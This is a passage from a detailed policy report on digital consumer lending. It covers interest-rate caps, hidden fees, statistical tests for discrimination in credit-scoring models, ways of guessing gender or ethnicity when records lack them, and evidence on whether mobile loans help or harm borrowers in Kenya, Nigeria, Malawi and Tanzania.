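Achieng, at 7%, would lose her loan under the first of these caps. Under the last, Tausi would stop making loans of this size to anyone. OJK didn't carry out the plan for short loans. From January 2025 it kept the cap at 0.3% for consumer loans under six months and lowered it to 0.2% only for longer ones, as ANTARA's *OJK tetapkan batas bunga harian baru bagi pinjaman online* reports. Baker McKenzie's *Indonesia* (2025) confirms the 0.3% cap for short consumer loans and reports a 0.275% cap for small business loans of six months or less.

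A percentage cap makes the smallest loans the hardest to profit from, because checking an applicant and sending the money costs about the same whatever the amount. At 0.3% a day, Tausi would have to lend a customer with Achieng's 7% risk about KSh 11,000 or more to make a profit. That is nearly four times what Achieng asked for, and she would be less likely to repay it. A regulator could avoid pushing lenders towards bigger loans by allowing a small fixed fee on top of the daily rate. A clerk could check this almost as easily as a cap on the daily rate alone.

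The best evidence comes from Chile, which lowered its maximum interest rate on consumer loans by 20 percentage points. The economists José Ignacio Cuesta and Alberto Sepúlveda found that the rates borrowers paid fell by 9% and the number of loans fell by 19%. They estimated that borrowers as a whole were worse off by the equivalent of 3.5% of average income, and that risky borrowers lost most. These were bank loans, much larger and longer than Tausi's. The estimate comes from a model that infers what a loan is worth to people from their willingness to take it. That assumption is doubtful when someone borrows to pay off their last loan, and studies of borrowers' welfare address it more directly.

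Nigeria's experience suggests what happens without a cap. *Instant loans shrink as new FCCPC rules tighten lending* (Usim, 2026) reports that lenders have become more selective since the regulations required them to assess whether a borrower can repay, and that people with unstable incomes are now less likely to be approved. The article gives no figures. Supporters of the rules would call this a success, since many of the refused applicants were borrowing to settle earlier debts.

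### Hidden fees and unlicensed lenders

A lender facing a cap on interest can add a service fee, sell insurance with the loan or deduct its fee before paying out. If Tausi sent Achieng KSh 2,550 and asked for KSh 3,000 a month later, the fee would still be KSh 450, but she would be paying 17.6% of the money she received, not 15%. A cap works only if it covers every charge and measures the total against the cash the borrower receives. Indonesia caps "economic benefits", a term broad enough to include fees as well as interest, and the Philippines limits interest and fees together. India's cooling-off rule shows the weakness of a narrower definition.

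Some lenders may leave the licensed market or look for a less strict regulator. Templars' *The FCCPC Sets Deadline for Registration of Digital Lenders* (2025), a law firm's briefing, notes that Nigeria's regulations exempt some firms licensed by the central bank, so two borrowers with similar app loans could have different protections. Indonesia has blocked thousands of illegal lending apps and websites since 2017, and more keep appearing. This doesn't show that the cap created illegal lenders, which were common before OJK wrote a cap into its rules. But borrowers whom licensed lenders refuse because of a cap may turn to illegal ones, and nobody has good figures on how many do.

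### The people a model refuses

A price cap doesn't prevent discrimination, and it can make approvals more unequal. Suppose Tausi approves 60 of every 100 men and 48 of every 100 women, a disparate-impact ratio of 0.8. If a cap forces it to lower its risk cut-off, and it then approves only 30 men and 18 women, the ratio drops to 0.6, although the model hasn't changed and every loan is cheaper.

Supporters of loan rules can reply that when a loan is dangerous, being refused it does less harm than getting it. This argument is strong where most borrowers are paying to extend old debts. It weakens as the rules succeed, because people who are refused lose more when loans are cheaper and safer. A country that has dealt with abusive pricing therefore has more reason to examine who is approved.

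Nigeria's regulations forbid discrimination and require lenders to notify people whose applications they decline. But they require the half-yearly reports to cover loans made, not applications refused, so the FCCPC could not use the reports to calculate approval rates for women, men or any other group.

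## Can discrimination be measured when nobody records who the borrowers are?

The obvious test for discrimination compares a lender's approval rates for women and men, so it requires data on refused applications and applicants' gender. Nigeria's regulator gets no figures on refused applications, and India's doesn't require digital lenders to record gender. Some tests require even more data, and a regulator should know what each one requires before it writes its reporting rules.

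### Four measures of fairness

In these formulas, P(approved | woman) is the probability that the lender approves an applicant who is a woman.

Approval parity means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man)

The disparate-impact ratio shows how far a lender is from parity:

disparate-impact ratio = P(approved | woman) ÷ P(approved | man)

Both ignore repayment. If women in some district were more likely than men to default, a lender could reach parity only by lending to more women who can't repay. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin warn in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2024) that defaulting would probably harm these women more than being refused a loan.

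Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and requires the lender to approve the same share of them in each group:

P(approved | woman who would repay) = P(approved | man who would repay)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this measure and illustrated it with FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores.

Calibration means that a score carries the same risk for everyone. If Tausi gives 500 women and 500 men a 7% probability of default, about 35 in each group should default:

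P(repays | woman with score s) = P(repays | man with score s)

Hurlin and colleagues point out that most machine learning models aim for this by design, so passing the test is weak evidence of fairness.

When two groups repay at different rates, a lender that satisfies one fairness measure will often fail another. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, found on seven credit datasets that lenders can come close to satisfying several at once. They prefer a stricter version of equal opportunity that also compares how often the lender approves people who later default. They argue that a wrong refusal and a bad loan harm the applicant in different ways, and that a lender should make each mistake equally often in both groups.

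| Measure | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Approval parity and the disparate-impact ratio | Every application, with the decision and the applicant's group |
| Calibration | Scores, repayments and groups of approved borrowers |
| Equal opportunity | All of the above, and whether refused applicants would have repaid |

### The calculation on a spreadsheet

Suppose Tausi gives the regulator one row per application, with the applicant's gender and the decision. Tausi approved 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the same rates as in the earlier example, so the disparate-impact ratio is 0.70.

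The regulator should then check whether chance could explain the gap. Tausi approved 51% of all applicants, and the test measures how far the two groups lie from that shared rate:

z = (0.60 − 0.42) ÷ √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 8

If Tausi treated the groups alike, z would be above 2 or below −2 in only about one sample in 20, so a value of 8 practically rules out chance. Hurlin and colleagues recommend formal tests like this over fixed rules such as the 0.8 threshold. Their test for approval parity is the ordinary chi-squared test, which common spreadsheet programs include. With two groups, its statistic equals z², here about 65, and any value above 3.84 counts as a significant difference.

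A regulator needs the approval ratio as well as the significance test. With 100,000 applicants of each gender, a gap of half a percentage point would give a z above 2 but matter to almost nobody, like Eshandi's tiny difference between women's and men's scores. With 20 applicants of each, approving 12 men and 8 women gives a ratio of 0.67, which could easily be due to chance. Both results also depend on the cut-off. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes that such a test assesses the model and its decision rule together, so a lender that moves its cut-off needs a new test.

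Tausi will probably reply that the women who applied had lower incomes, and it could be right. Suppose 700 of the men but only 250 of the women earn more than KSh 20,000 a month, and Tausi approves 72% of the higher earners and 32% of the lower earners, regardless of gender. It will then approve 600 men and 420 women. The regulator can check this explanation by sorting applicants into income bands and comparing men's and women's approval rates within each band.

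*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that this comparison works only if the analyst has every relevant fact. The Lendingkart audit suggested that a lender choosing its own controls can also explain away a real gap, for example by comparing only applicants with the same phone model. A regulator should therefore choose the bands before it sees the results.

### What default rates can and can't show

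The economist Gary Becker suggested testing for discrimination by looking at what happens after the lending decision. Suppose 7% of Tausi's approved women default, compared with 12% of its approved men. If the true default rates were equal, samples of this size would show a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The natural explanation is that Tausi holds women to a higher standard, so only the safest women get loans.

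The same figures can arise when the standard is identical. Say Tausi charges KSh 750 on its KSh 3,000 loans and approves anyone whose probability of default is below 16%, its break-even point at that fee. Its applicants fall into three groups:

| Real probability of default | Men | Women | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 336 | Approve |
| 15% | 420 | 84 | Approve |
| 30% | 400 | 580 | Refuse |

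Tausi approves 600 men and 420 women. About 72 of the men (9 + 63) default, or 12%, compared with about 30 of the women (17 + 13), or 7%. Tausi applies the same risk limit to both groups. The approved women are safer on average because most of them were far below the limit, while most of the approved men only just qualified.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality misleads researchers in practice as well as in theory. They developed a test that jointly estimates each group's spread of risk and the threshold applied to it, but running the test requires a statistician.

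Still, the invented table depends on an unusual pattern, in which women outnumber men among the safest and the riskiest applicants but not in between. If the share of women rose steadily with risk, approved women would default at least as often as approved men under a single bar. If it fell steadily, a larger share of women than of men would be approved. Lower approval together with lower default is therefore much stronger evidence than either alone, and the regulator can reasonably ask Tausi to show that its applicants follow such a pattern.

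The regulator can check more directly with Tausi's scores. It can take borrowers whom the model put just inside the limit, at a predicted risk of 14% to 16%, and compare how often the women and the men defaulted. If the women default at 9% and the men at 15%, the model overstates women's risk, and Tausi has probably refused loans to women just outside the limit who would have repaid them. Tausi may need several months of loans to get enough borrowers in such a narrow band.

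### The applicants whose repayment nobody sees

Equal opportunity is harder to measure. Of the 420 women Tausi approved, about 391 repaid. The measure divides that number by all the women who would have repaid, including an unknown number of the 580 whom Tausi refused. If none of those 580 would have repaid, Tausi approved 100% of creditworthy women. If all of them would have, it approved 391 ÷ 971, or 40%. The same calculation for men gives anything from 57% to 100%. The ranges overlap too much to show whether Tausi approved creditworthy women and men at different rates.

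Lenders can observe defaults only among the applicants they fund, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem doesn't affect approval parity, since a regulator can calculate parity without knowing who repaid. Large banks face the problem too. The experiments in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used a random sample of 7,414 from more than 360,000 applications to Commonwealth Bank in Australia. The researchers had to estimate whether unfunded applicants would have defaulted, as lenders do with reject inference.

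Auditors can observe repayment instead of estimating it if the lender approves a small random sample of the applicants it refused. Suppose Tausi lends to 100 of the refused women and 100 of the refused men, picked at random, and 80 of the women and 65 of the men repay. That implies that about 464 of the 580 women it refused were creditworthy, and about 260 of the 400 men.

women: 391 ÷ (391 + 464) = 46%

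men: 528 ÷ (528 + 260) = 67%

Among applicants who would repay, women have a 46% chance of getting a loan and men have a 67% chance. With 200 trial loans, the margins of error are a few points either way, so the gap is real. The trial costs Tausi about KSh 86,000 if the fee is KSh 750 and it recovers nothing from defaulters.

The trial also helps separate the two explanations for the default rates. If Tausi had used one bar, as in the table, about 70 in each group of 100 would have repaid. Equal opportunity would still have failed, by 49% to 65%, because a larger share of the creditworthy women had a 30% risk, so a gap in equal opportunity doesn't prove a double standard either.

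A Nigerian lender has already run a trial like this on a much larger scale. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes the trial, which included 46,937 people, 8% of the lender's new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender approved half of them regardless of credit score and applied its usual threshold to the rest. Initial loan limits ranged from about $2.75 to $35.75. The lender often runs experiments as part of its normal business, so a regulator's request for one would not be unusual.

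Trial loans are risky for borrowers, since the lender expects many to default. A regulator could keep the loans small and bar the lender from reporting defaults on them to a credit bureau.

### Guessing gender from a name

All these calculations use the applicant's gender. If Tausi recorded only names, an auditor could use software to guess gender from them, often accurately. *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (2022) reviews earlier tools, including one that identified the gender of 95.2% of a group of New York Facebook users from their first names and another that reached 80.4% with Twitter usernames.

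Wrong guesses mix the groups together. If the software is right 90% of the time, the 1,000 people it labels as women include 100 men, and their approval rate is:

0.9 × 42% + 0.1 × 60% = 43.8%

The people it labels as men have an approval rate of 58.2%. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 14.4, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.75.

| Share of genders guessed correctly | Gap in approvals (points) | Disparate-impact ratio |
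|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.0 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 16.2 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 14.4 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 10.8 | 0.81 |

At 80% accuracy the lender passes the 0.8 test, although nothing about its lending has changed. An auditor who knows the accuracy can undo the damage. When the groups are the same size and the software is equally accurate for both:

real gap = measured gap ÷ (2 × accuracy − 1)

Here that gives 14.4 ÷ 0.8 = 18. To estimate the accuracy, the auditor could phone a few hundred applicants and ask.

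The correction assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to approvals. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that guessed labels have often exaggerated gaps in practice, and shows how errors can push the result in either direction. In an extreme case, if the software mislabelled 100 women whom Tausi approved and 100 men whom it refused, the measured gap would be 38 points, more than twice the real one. The paper suggests using probabilities instead of firm guesses, so that a person with an ambiguous name counts as, say, 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man. This removes several sources of error, but not all of them.

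### Ethnicity, caste and religion

Borrowers' race is hard to guess, and the errors can vary with income. The US method combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that in North Carolina this method misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and more than 65% in the richest. An auditor using it would count many better-off Black borrowers as white. The borrowers still classified as Black would be poorer than Black borrowers overall, which would tend to widen the measured gap.

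The method also needs detailed census data on surnames, which most countries don't have. Dasanaike instead gave names to language models and asked them to choose each person's group from a list. The best of the six models did well where names indicate a person's group and poorly elsewhere.

| What the model guessed | Records used | Correct guesses | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
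| Caste, in four categories | Land records in Bihar, India | 74% | 25% |
| Caste, in four categories | Village council heads in Rajasthan, India | 57% | 25% |
| Religious sect, in seven categories | Lebanese voter roll | 64% | 14% |

In Bihar, many people have surnames that reveal their caste, and the model identified 97% of people from the Scheduled Castes, the official term for historically disadvantaged Dalit communities. In Rajasthan it identified 48%. A better model can't recover information that names don't contain. An auditor comparing lenders in the two states might conclude that caste gaps were smaller in Rajasthan only because the model identified caste less accurately there.

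The model estimated groups' shares of whole populations more accurately in some places than others. In a sample of Indian voters, its estimates of the Hindu and Muslim shares were within half a percentage point of the census. In Uganda, it put the Baganda, the largest group, at 24.7% of voters, against 16.5% in the census. Dasanaike didn't test the model in Kenya, so a Kenyan regulator would have to validate the method on people whose ethnicity is already known.

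The guesses can also be misused. A file listing a million Kenyans by phone number, location and probable ethnicity would be useful to political campaigns and to anyone planning violence. A lender that produced such labels for an audit could secretly use them in its credit model. Many people would object to a state agency assigning them a caste or religion, whether or not the guess was correct. France forbids collecting racial and ethnic data.

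A regulator could reduce these risks by asking a statistics office to do the matching, return only totals and then delete the names. It should also avoid sending names to a foreign company's model. It could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, but the best of those that Dasanaike tried on the Indian records got 56% of castes right in Bihar, against 74% for the leading commercial model.

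Gender is simpler to record, because national identity cards in Kenya and India state the holder's sex and lenders commonly check identity before a first loan. A regulator could require lenders to copy the sex field into a separate file for testing, which the scoring model could not access.

### Surveys and paired applications

A regulator can also have a survey firm phone a random sample of Tausi's applicants, including those it refused, and ask them to volunteer their gender, ethnicity or religion. About 125 women and 125 men would be enough to detect an 18-point gap in approval rates. The main weakness is that people who received a loan may be more willing to answer than people who didn't. The survey firm can check this by comparing the approval rates of those who answered and those who didn't, since Tausi's records cover both.

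Application records also leave out people who never applied. Smith (2025), in *The Gendered Algorithm*, interviewed people who build and manage lending apps in poorer countries and surveyed users of one Kenyan lender. Both women and men reported benefits, but gender differences in access to the app and in its use persisted, and developers did little about them. A lender could approve women and men at the same rate while reaching far fewer women, which only a household survey would reveal.

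In paired testing, two applicants who differ only in gender ask the same lender for the same loan. The regulator looks at the pairs that got different answers. Say that among 200 pairs, Tausi approves only the man in 30 cases and only the woman in 10. The calculation fits in one cell:

(30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

Anything above 3.84 is unlikely to be chance, so this would be strong evidence of unequal treatment.

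Paired testing suits lenders whose loan officers make the decisions, such as the Mexican bank Banco Anonimo. It is less useful with phone-based models, partly because each tester would need a working phone and months of believable mobile-money texts. If the model never receives the applicant's gender, two testers with identical phone records will get identical scores, even if the model penalises cheap phones that mostly women own. Paired testing detects different treatment of matching people, so it misses proxies like this, which are the likelier problem at Tausi. Submitting invented applicants may also break identity rules unless the law exempts the regulator.

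### An audit with East African data

Kanziga and colleagues had the demographic labels most audits lack, because their survey interviewers had asked about gender, schooling and location. Their model predicts whether a person has a bank account, which they used as a stand-in for a loan decision. The data cover 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda between 2016 and 2018, about 14% of whom had an account.

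The model has two parts. A simple scorecard, whose weights anyone can read, makes a prediction, and a machine learning component then corrects it. For each person the researchers calculated an interpretability ratio, the share of the result that comes from the readable part:

interpretability ratio = scorecard prediction ÷ (scorecard prediction + size of the correction)

The researchers call a prediction fully interpretable if it scores 0.9 or above, and driven by machine learning if it scores below 0.7. A lender would struggle to give a clear reason for a decision in the lower band. The researchers checked whether some groups fall in that band more often than others, and compared how often the model predicted an account for each group.

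| Group, and who they compared it with | Predictions below 0.7 | Same, for the comparison group | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, with men | 59.4% | 59.5% | 0.43 |
| Rural people, with urban | 66.4% | 48.2% | 0.31 |
| Primary schooling or less, with secondary or more | 68.3% | 35.9% | 0.03 |
| Ugandans, with Kenyans | 70.2% | 48.4% | 0.22 |

The gaps of 18 points for rural people, 32 for people with little schooling and 22 for Ugandans are large, and a test of approval rates alone would not reveal them. But the formula alone produces part of the pattern. A correction of 0.05 to a prediction of 0.60 gives a ratio of 0.92, while the same correction to a prediction of 0.10 gives 0.67. Groups that rarely have bank accounts get low predictions, so they tend to land in the lower band. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio depends on the size of the prediction. This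 can't fully explain the gaps, since women also got low predictions but landed in the lower band no more often than men.

The paper's text incorrectly states that the model falls short of the 0.8 disparate-impact standard for every characteristic except gender. The paper's results give women a ratio of 0.43, meaning the model predicted accounts for women less than half as often as for men. A supervisor who read only the text would wrongly clear the model on gender.

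Neither set of figures measures discrimination in lending. A person may lack a bank account because the nearest branch is far away, which has little to do with whether they would repay a loan. The researchers say that the model mostly reflects existing inequality and that the size of the gaps won't carry over to default prediction. Each country's survey also comes from a single year, so differences between countries may partly reflect differences between survey years.

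The study's calculations take little computing power. The code is about 800 lines long and finishes in under five minutes on a laptop. The machine learning correction raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.869 overall. Among respondents with little schooling, no phone or no formal job, it raised the AUC from 0.782 to 0.840, though the margins of error were wide. A lender using any two-part model should be able to show supervisors that its correction improves predictions enough to justify giving some customers vaguer reasons. But the study depended on interviewers having recorded who people were, and a supervisor without those labels couldn't repeat it.

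### Small changes that reverse a verdict

Even with complete records, a fairness test can give different answers about nearly identical models. Hurlin and colleagues trained six types of model on 1,000 German loans, 310 of them to women. Most of the models failed the tests when they could use gender, but only the neural network clearly failed without it. They then rebuilt one of the passing models, a decision tree, giving the training software a different range of settings to choose from. Its AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.839, and it failed almost every fairness test.

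They traced the problem by giving every applicant the same value for one feature at a time and repeating the test. Setting "has a telephone" to "no" for everyone made the tree pass and lowered the AUC only to 0.833. Telephone ownership on its own had little connection with either gender or default, so an auditor checking features one by one would probably have ignored it. Removing a feature and retraining often failed because the new model used other features in its place.

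Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because with 310 women and 690 men the test would often miss a gap smaller than about nine points. The researchers also tested the German models on the same loans they had used to train them. They used separate loans for training and testing in a larger Taiwanese dataset, where only two of the models failed on approval parity.

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, took the Taiwanese data as proof of deeply embedded bias because the other features could predict a customer's gender with an AUC of 0.65. But a model may have enough information to predict gender without using it to women's disadvantage, so a regulator should treat predictable gender as a reason to test approvals for discrimination, not as proof of it.

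Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census survey data to measure how unstable audits are. Rerunning an audit with a different random starting point and sample changed the recommended remedy in 54% of comparisons. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed it in 37%. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods that adjust the model and used the full set to measure the results, so the study doesn't show that an audit can do without them. Because the recommendation often changes between runs, a regulator should ask for the results of several runs before acting on one.

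### What closing a gap costs in accuracy

Lenders often argue that a fairer model would predict worse. Alcarva (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The models didn't use sensitive characteristics, but a simple model still had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group. A neural network predicted better (an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734) but had a worse ratio of 0.58.

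Alcarva then used reweighing, which gives some past loans more weight in training. If few members of the disadvantaged group are among the borrowers who repaid, the loans of those who did get extra weight. This raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points, or Gini by 2.2 points. By that measure Tausi would lose little, though the study covers only one European lender, whose loans were followed for a year.

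The accuracy lost in narrowing the gap between groups depends heavily on the method. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, changing three models' decisions after training closed 96% to 97% of the gap for each model, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and another lost almost 16. Tomar found that a similar method cut accuracy by 13 points for both the population and the worst-off group, so it narrowed the gap by making the model worse for everyone.

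A lender can sometimes reduce disparate impact without losing much accuracy by training the same model many times and choosing among the versions. In the experiments in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), the versions with the highest and lowest disparate impact were often about 20% apart on that measure, while their accuracy usually differed by less than 5%. Tausi could train 50 versions and keep the accurate one with the least disparate impact on women, but only if it knew which of its past applicants were women.

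## Can an audit tell a harmful loan from a helpful one?

A lender that treats women and men alike can still harm both. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to know what happens to borrowers after they get the money. The lender's profits are a poor guide, because a borrower who struggles to repay can be more profitable than one who repays on time.

### Why a lender may prefer a struggling customer

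Suppose Tausi Credit lends KSh 1,000 for 30 days at a fee of 15%. As an annual rate, that is:

15% × 365 ÷ 30 = 182.5%

Njeri repays on day 30, and Tausi earns KSh 150 in fees. Brian can't repay, so he pays KSh 150 on day 30 and again on day 60 to extend the loan, then clears it with KSh 1,150 on day 90. Tausi earns KSh 450 in fees from him. If each loan costs Tausi KSh 150 to run, Njeri's fee only covers the cost, while Brian's fees leave a profit of KSh 300. Tausi would make money on customers like Brian even if a quarter of them defaulted after paying for two extensions, since the break-even default rate is 300 ÷ 1,150, or 26%.

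A model trained to predict default would rank Njeri above Brian, and one trained to predict profit would do the reverse, even if nobody at Tausi intended it. The two kinds of model don't always differ much in practice. Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues found that a Mexican lender earned about as much with either, so the danger depends on how much of a lender's income comes from late payers.

Late fees kept a digital lender in Malawi from losing money on its loans. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, studied Kutchova, a loan that a bank issues through the mobile-money service of the phone company Airtel. The loan is due in 15 days with a 10% fee. The lender adds 12.5% if borrowers miss the deadline and another 10% if they are still in debt 15 days later. Among 55,601 loans, borrowers repaid 38% on time and 47% in full but late.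 The loans repaid on time returned 110% of the money lent, and the late ones 127%. Across all loans, including defaults, the lender got back about 105%. Without the late fees, it would have got back roughly 97%.

A separate firm scored Kutchova's customers on "predicted profitability". Brailovskaya and colleagues couldn't see the algorithm and suspect that it actually predicted repayment. But they point out that the ideal customer for such a lender can repay and overlooks fees, so a later version of the algorithm might well give such people high scores.

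They also found that the lender's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5%, a fifth of what it actually charged. Although they had been working with Airtel, they learned this only when they received the loan records. An auditor who examined only the scoring model would have missed it.

### What the loans do to borrowers

A borrower who is worse off after a loan might have ended up worse off anyway, so researchers need to compare borrowers with similar people who didn't get a loan. Three studies of digital credit in Africa make this comparison.

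The Nigerian trial in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* created a comparison group by approving some applicants at random. The other two studies compare people whose credit scores fell just above the lender's cut-off with people just below it. These groups are nearly identical, except that only one could borrow. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) used this method on M-Shwari in Kenya, and Brailovskaya and colleagues used it on Kutchova.

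| | Kenya | Nigeria | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and price of the loan | One month, 7.5% | 28 days, 15–22% a month | 15 days, 10% |
| Late fee | 7.5% | None | 12.5%, then 10% |
| Typical loan | $4.80 | $15 for a first loan | $1.40 |
| People in the sample | 6,000 | 1,618 | 3,996 |
| Time covered | At least 18 months | About 3 months | 3 to 9 months |
| Clearest effect | Households 6.3 points less likely to cut spending after a shock | Well-being up 0.28 standard deviations | 12 points more people satisfied with their finances |
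| No clear effect on | Savings, productive assets | Income, spending, coping with shocks | Debt, savings, an index of financial security |

None of the three studies found that the loans hurt the average borrower. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks* found that people who could get M-Shwari loans reported spending more on education.

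The studies disagree about whether loans help people through emergencies. The Kenyan households coped better, the Nigerian borrowers didn't, and almost nobody in Malawi used Kutchova for emergencies. A loan of $1.40 couldn't have helped much there, since the median emergency cost $26. The Kenyan and Nigerian results conflict less than they appear to. When the Nigerian team rebuilt the Kenyan measure on its own data, the margin of error was about 13 points either way, wide enough to include the Kenyan result or an equally large harm. The Kenyan borrowers had also held their accounts for at least 18 months, which gave them more time to run into an emergency.

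The rise in well-being in Nigeria is surprisingly large, given that the loans added only about $30 of borrowing per person. It came mostly from fewer symptoms of depression, and it exceeds the average of about 0.1 standard deviations that the paper cites for cash transfers. But the analysis covers only 1,618 of the 46,937 people in the trial. When the researchers phoned, borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received, so the survey may have measured some of the relief of getting the money before the strain of repaying it. Offering people a larger first loan had no measurable effect on their well-being.

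The Nigerian trial also provides some evidence against a debt trap. New applicants put their chance of borrowing again within 30 days at 62%, but only 42% did. In a comparable US study of payday loans (short, expensive advances on wages), inexperienced borrowers underestimated how often they would borrow again. However, 23% of the Nigerian borrowers defaulted at least once, and some may have borrowed less than they expected because the lender then stopped lending to them.

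These results don't show that a lender like Tausi is harmless. The Nigerian lender doesn't charge a late fee, the feature that matters most, so it has no customers like Brian. The Malawian lender does, but the people near its cut-off borrowed about $2 each over nine months, too little to ruin anyone.

Loans can also badly hurt a minority of borrowers even when the average borrower gains. If 97 borrowers each gain KSh 100 from a loan and three each lose KSh 2,000, the average gain is KSh 37. *Mobile Instant Credit*, a research review by Innovations for Poverty Action, can therefore report both that no causal study has found harm to the average consumer and that descriptive evidence of risks is growing.

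*Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) found that a Mexican lender's borrowers were 21% less likely to default when their loans took twenty hours to arrive instead of ten. The borrowers and loans were otherwise similar, so the speed of delivery caused some of the defaults.

*Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, by Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with a lender in sub-Saharan Africa, covering people whose loans were 90 to 150 days overdue. Offering them four weekly instalments raised the share who paid anything from 16% to 25%. The offer didn't improve their welfare beyond letting them borrow again, and messages promising a new loan in return for repayment may have increased their stress. Higher recoveries therefore don't show that a lender's customers are better off.

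### What millions of loan records show

Loan records show the minority that averages hide. In a pilot with CGAP that began in 2017, Tanzania's central bank asked the three largest digital lenders for every transaction over 23 months and received data on more than 20 million loans to 5.1 million accounts.

Borrowers were late in repaying about 40% of the loans and defaulted on roughly 20%, according to CGAP's *How Regulators Can Foster More Responsible Digital Credit*. CGAP's *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa* puts defaults at 17% using the same data. First-time borrowers with loans under about $5 defaulted nearly 40% of the time. At such rates, a lender is using loans to find out who will repay, and borrowers who don't may end up on a credit bureau's list.

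About 3% of borrowers took five loans and repaid every one late, at average annual rates above 700%. That would be around 150,000 people if each account belonged to one person. The lenders kept offering them loans on terms that hadn't worked. Other customers learned from experience and moved from strings of short loans to longer, cheaper ones. An auditor who looked at the average customer would have missed both groups.

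Kenya's competition authority repeated the exercise with records from January 2019 to March 2020. In *Report on the Competition Authority of Kenya Digital Credit Market Inquiry*, Putman, Mazer and Blackmon (2021) analysed six products from the lenders that replied, identifying them only by letter. They calculated an effective annual rate based on the number of days the borrower actually kept the money. The median was 96.5% and the mean 280.5%, so a small share of customers paid extremely high rates.

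A high effective rate doesn't by itself show harm. If Njeri repaid her KSh 1,150 after a week instead of a month, her rate would rise from 183% to 782%, although she would have paid the same fee and got out of debt sooner. Putman and colleagues give early repayment as one reason for the very high rates, so a regulator should look at why borrowers paid them.

The records are several years old, and the market has grown since. TanzaniaInvest's *Tanzania Digital Credit Grows 32%, Digital Savings Value Triples* reports that Tanzanians took out TZS 5.6 trillion of digital credit in 2025. The default rates may have changed, but a regulator can still use the same method.

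The Tanzanian pilot cost about $70,000, or a third of a US cent per loan, according to CGAP's *Market Monitoring for Financial Consumer Protection* (2022). Five central bank employees were directly involved, and a consulting firm cleaned and analysed the data. The lenders took more than six months to send all their data, partly because some had never reported to the central bank. CGAP's main advice is to ask for the date on which each borrower repaid, and to keep interest, initial fees and late fees in separate columns. Without these details, a regulator can't compute some of the most useful signs of predatory lending.

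### Four signs that need no access to the model

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so a regulator should treat a bad figure as a reason to request more data, not as proof of harm.

**Income from late and rollover fees.** The regulator adds up what the lender earned from customers who didn't repay on time:

share = (late fees + rollover fees) ÷ (all interest and fees)

For Njeri this is zero, and for Brian it is 300 ÷ 450, or 67%. Published figures allow rough estimates for real lenders. At one Kenyan bank, which Putman and colleagues call Provider A, late and rollover fees made up about 3% of the annualised cost of borrowing. At Provider F, penalties made up about 10%, and two thirds of customers had paid one. In Malawi, late fees were nearly half of all fees on loans that borrowers repaid in full.

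A lender can reply that chasing late payers costs money, or that its customers are forgetful and not poor. Forgetfulness explains part of the Malawian figure. When a Kutchova loan falls due, Airtel adds the late fee before taking the money from the borrower's mobile-money account. Of the loans that borrowers didn't repay on time, 19.5% were settled within a day because the money was already there. Collecting an hour earlier would have spared these borrowers the fee. Younger and better-educated customers paid more in late fees, so they weren't the poorest people. But for 56.5% of the late loans, the account held too little money on the due date and the borrower repaid in full later, so a shortage of money explains more of the late payments than forgetfulness does.

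To tell harmful loans from helpful ones, the regulator needs each borrower's account balance at the deadline and the number of days they were late. It should also count the borrowers who repeatedly pay late, since one late payment may only reflect a bad month, but a customer who is late on every loan probably has the wrong loan. CGAP suggested that the Bank of Tanzania track the percentage of borrowers with more than three consecutive late loans. The regulator can also compare the fees charged with the published ones at the same time, which would have exposed the Malawian lender's 12.5% charge immediately.

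**Time between repayment and the next loan.** Suppose Njeri likes Tausi and borrows again in March and May. A third customer, Mercy, twice repays a loan on its due date and takes a new one the same day.

| | Fees paid | New money received | Loans on Tausi's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Njeri, three separate loans | KSh 450 | KSh 3,000 | Three, all repaid on time |
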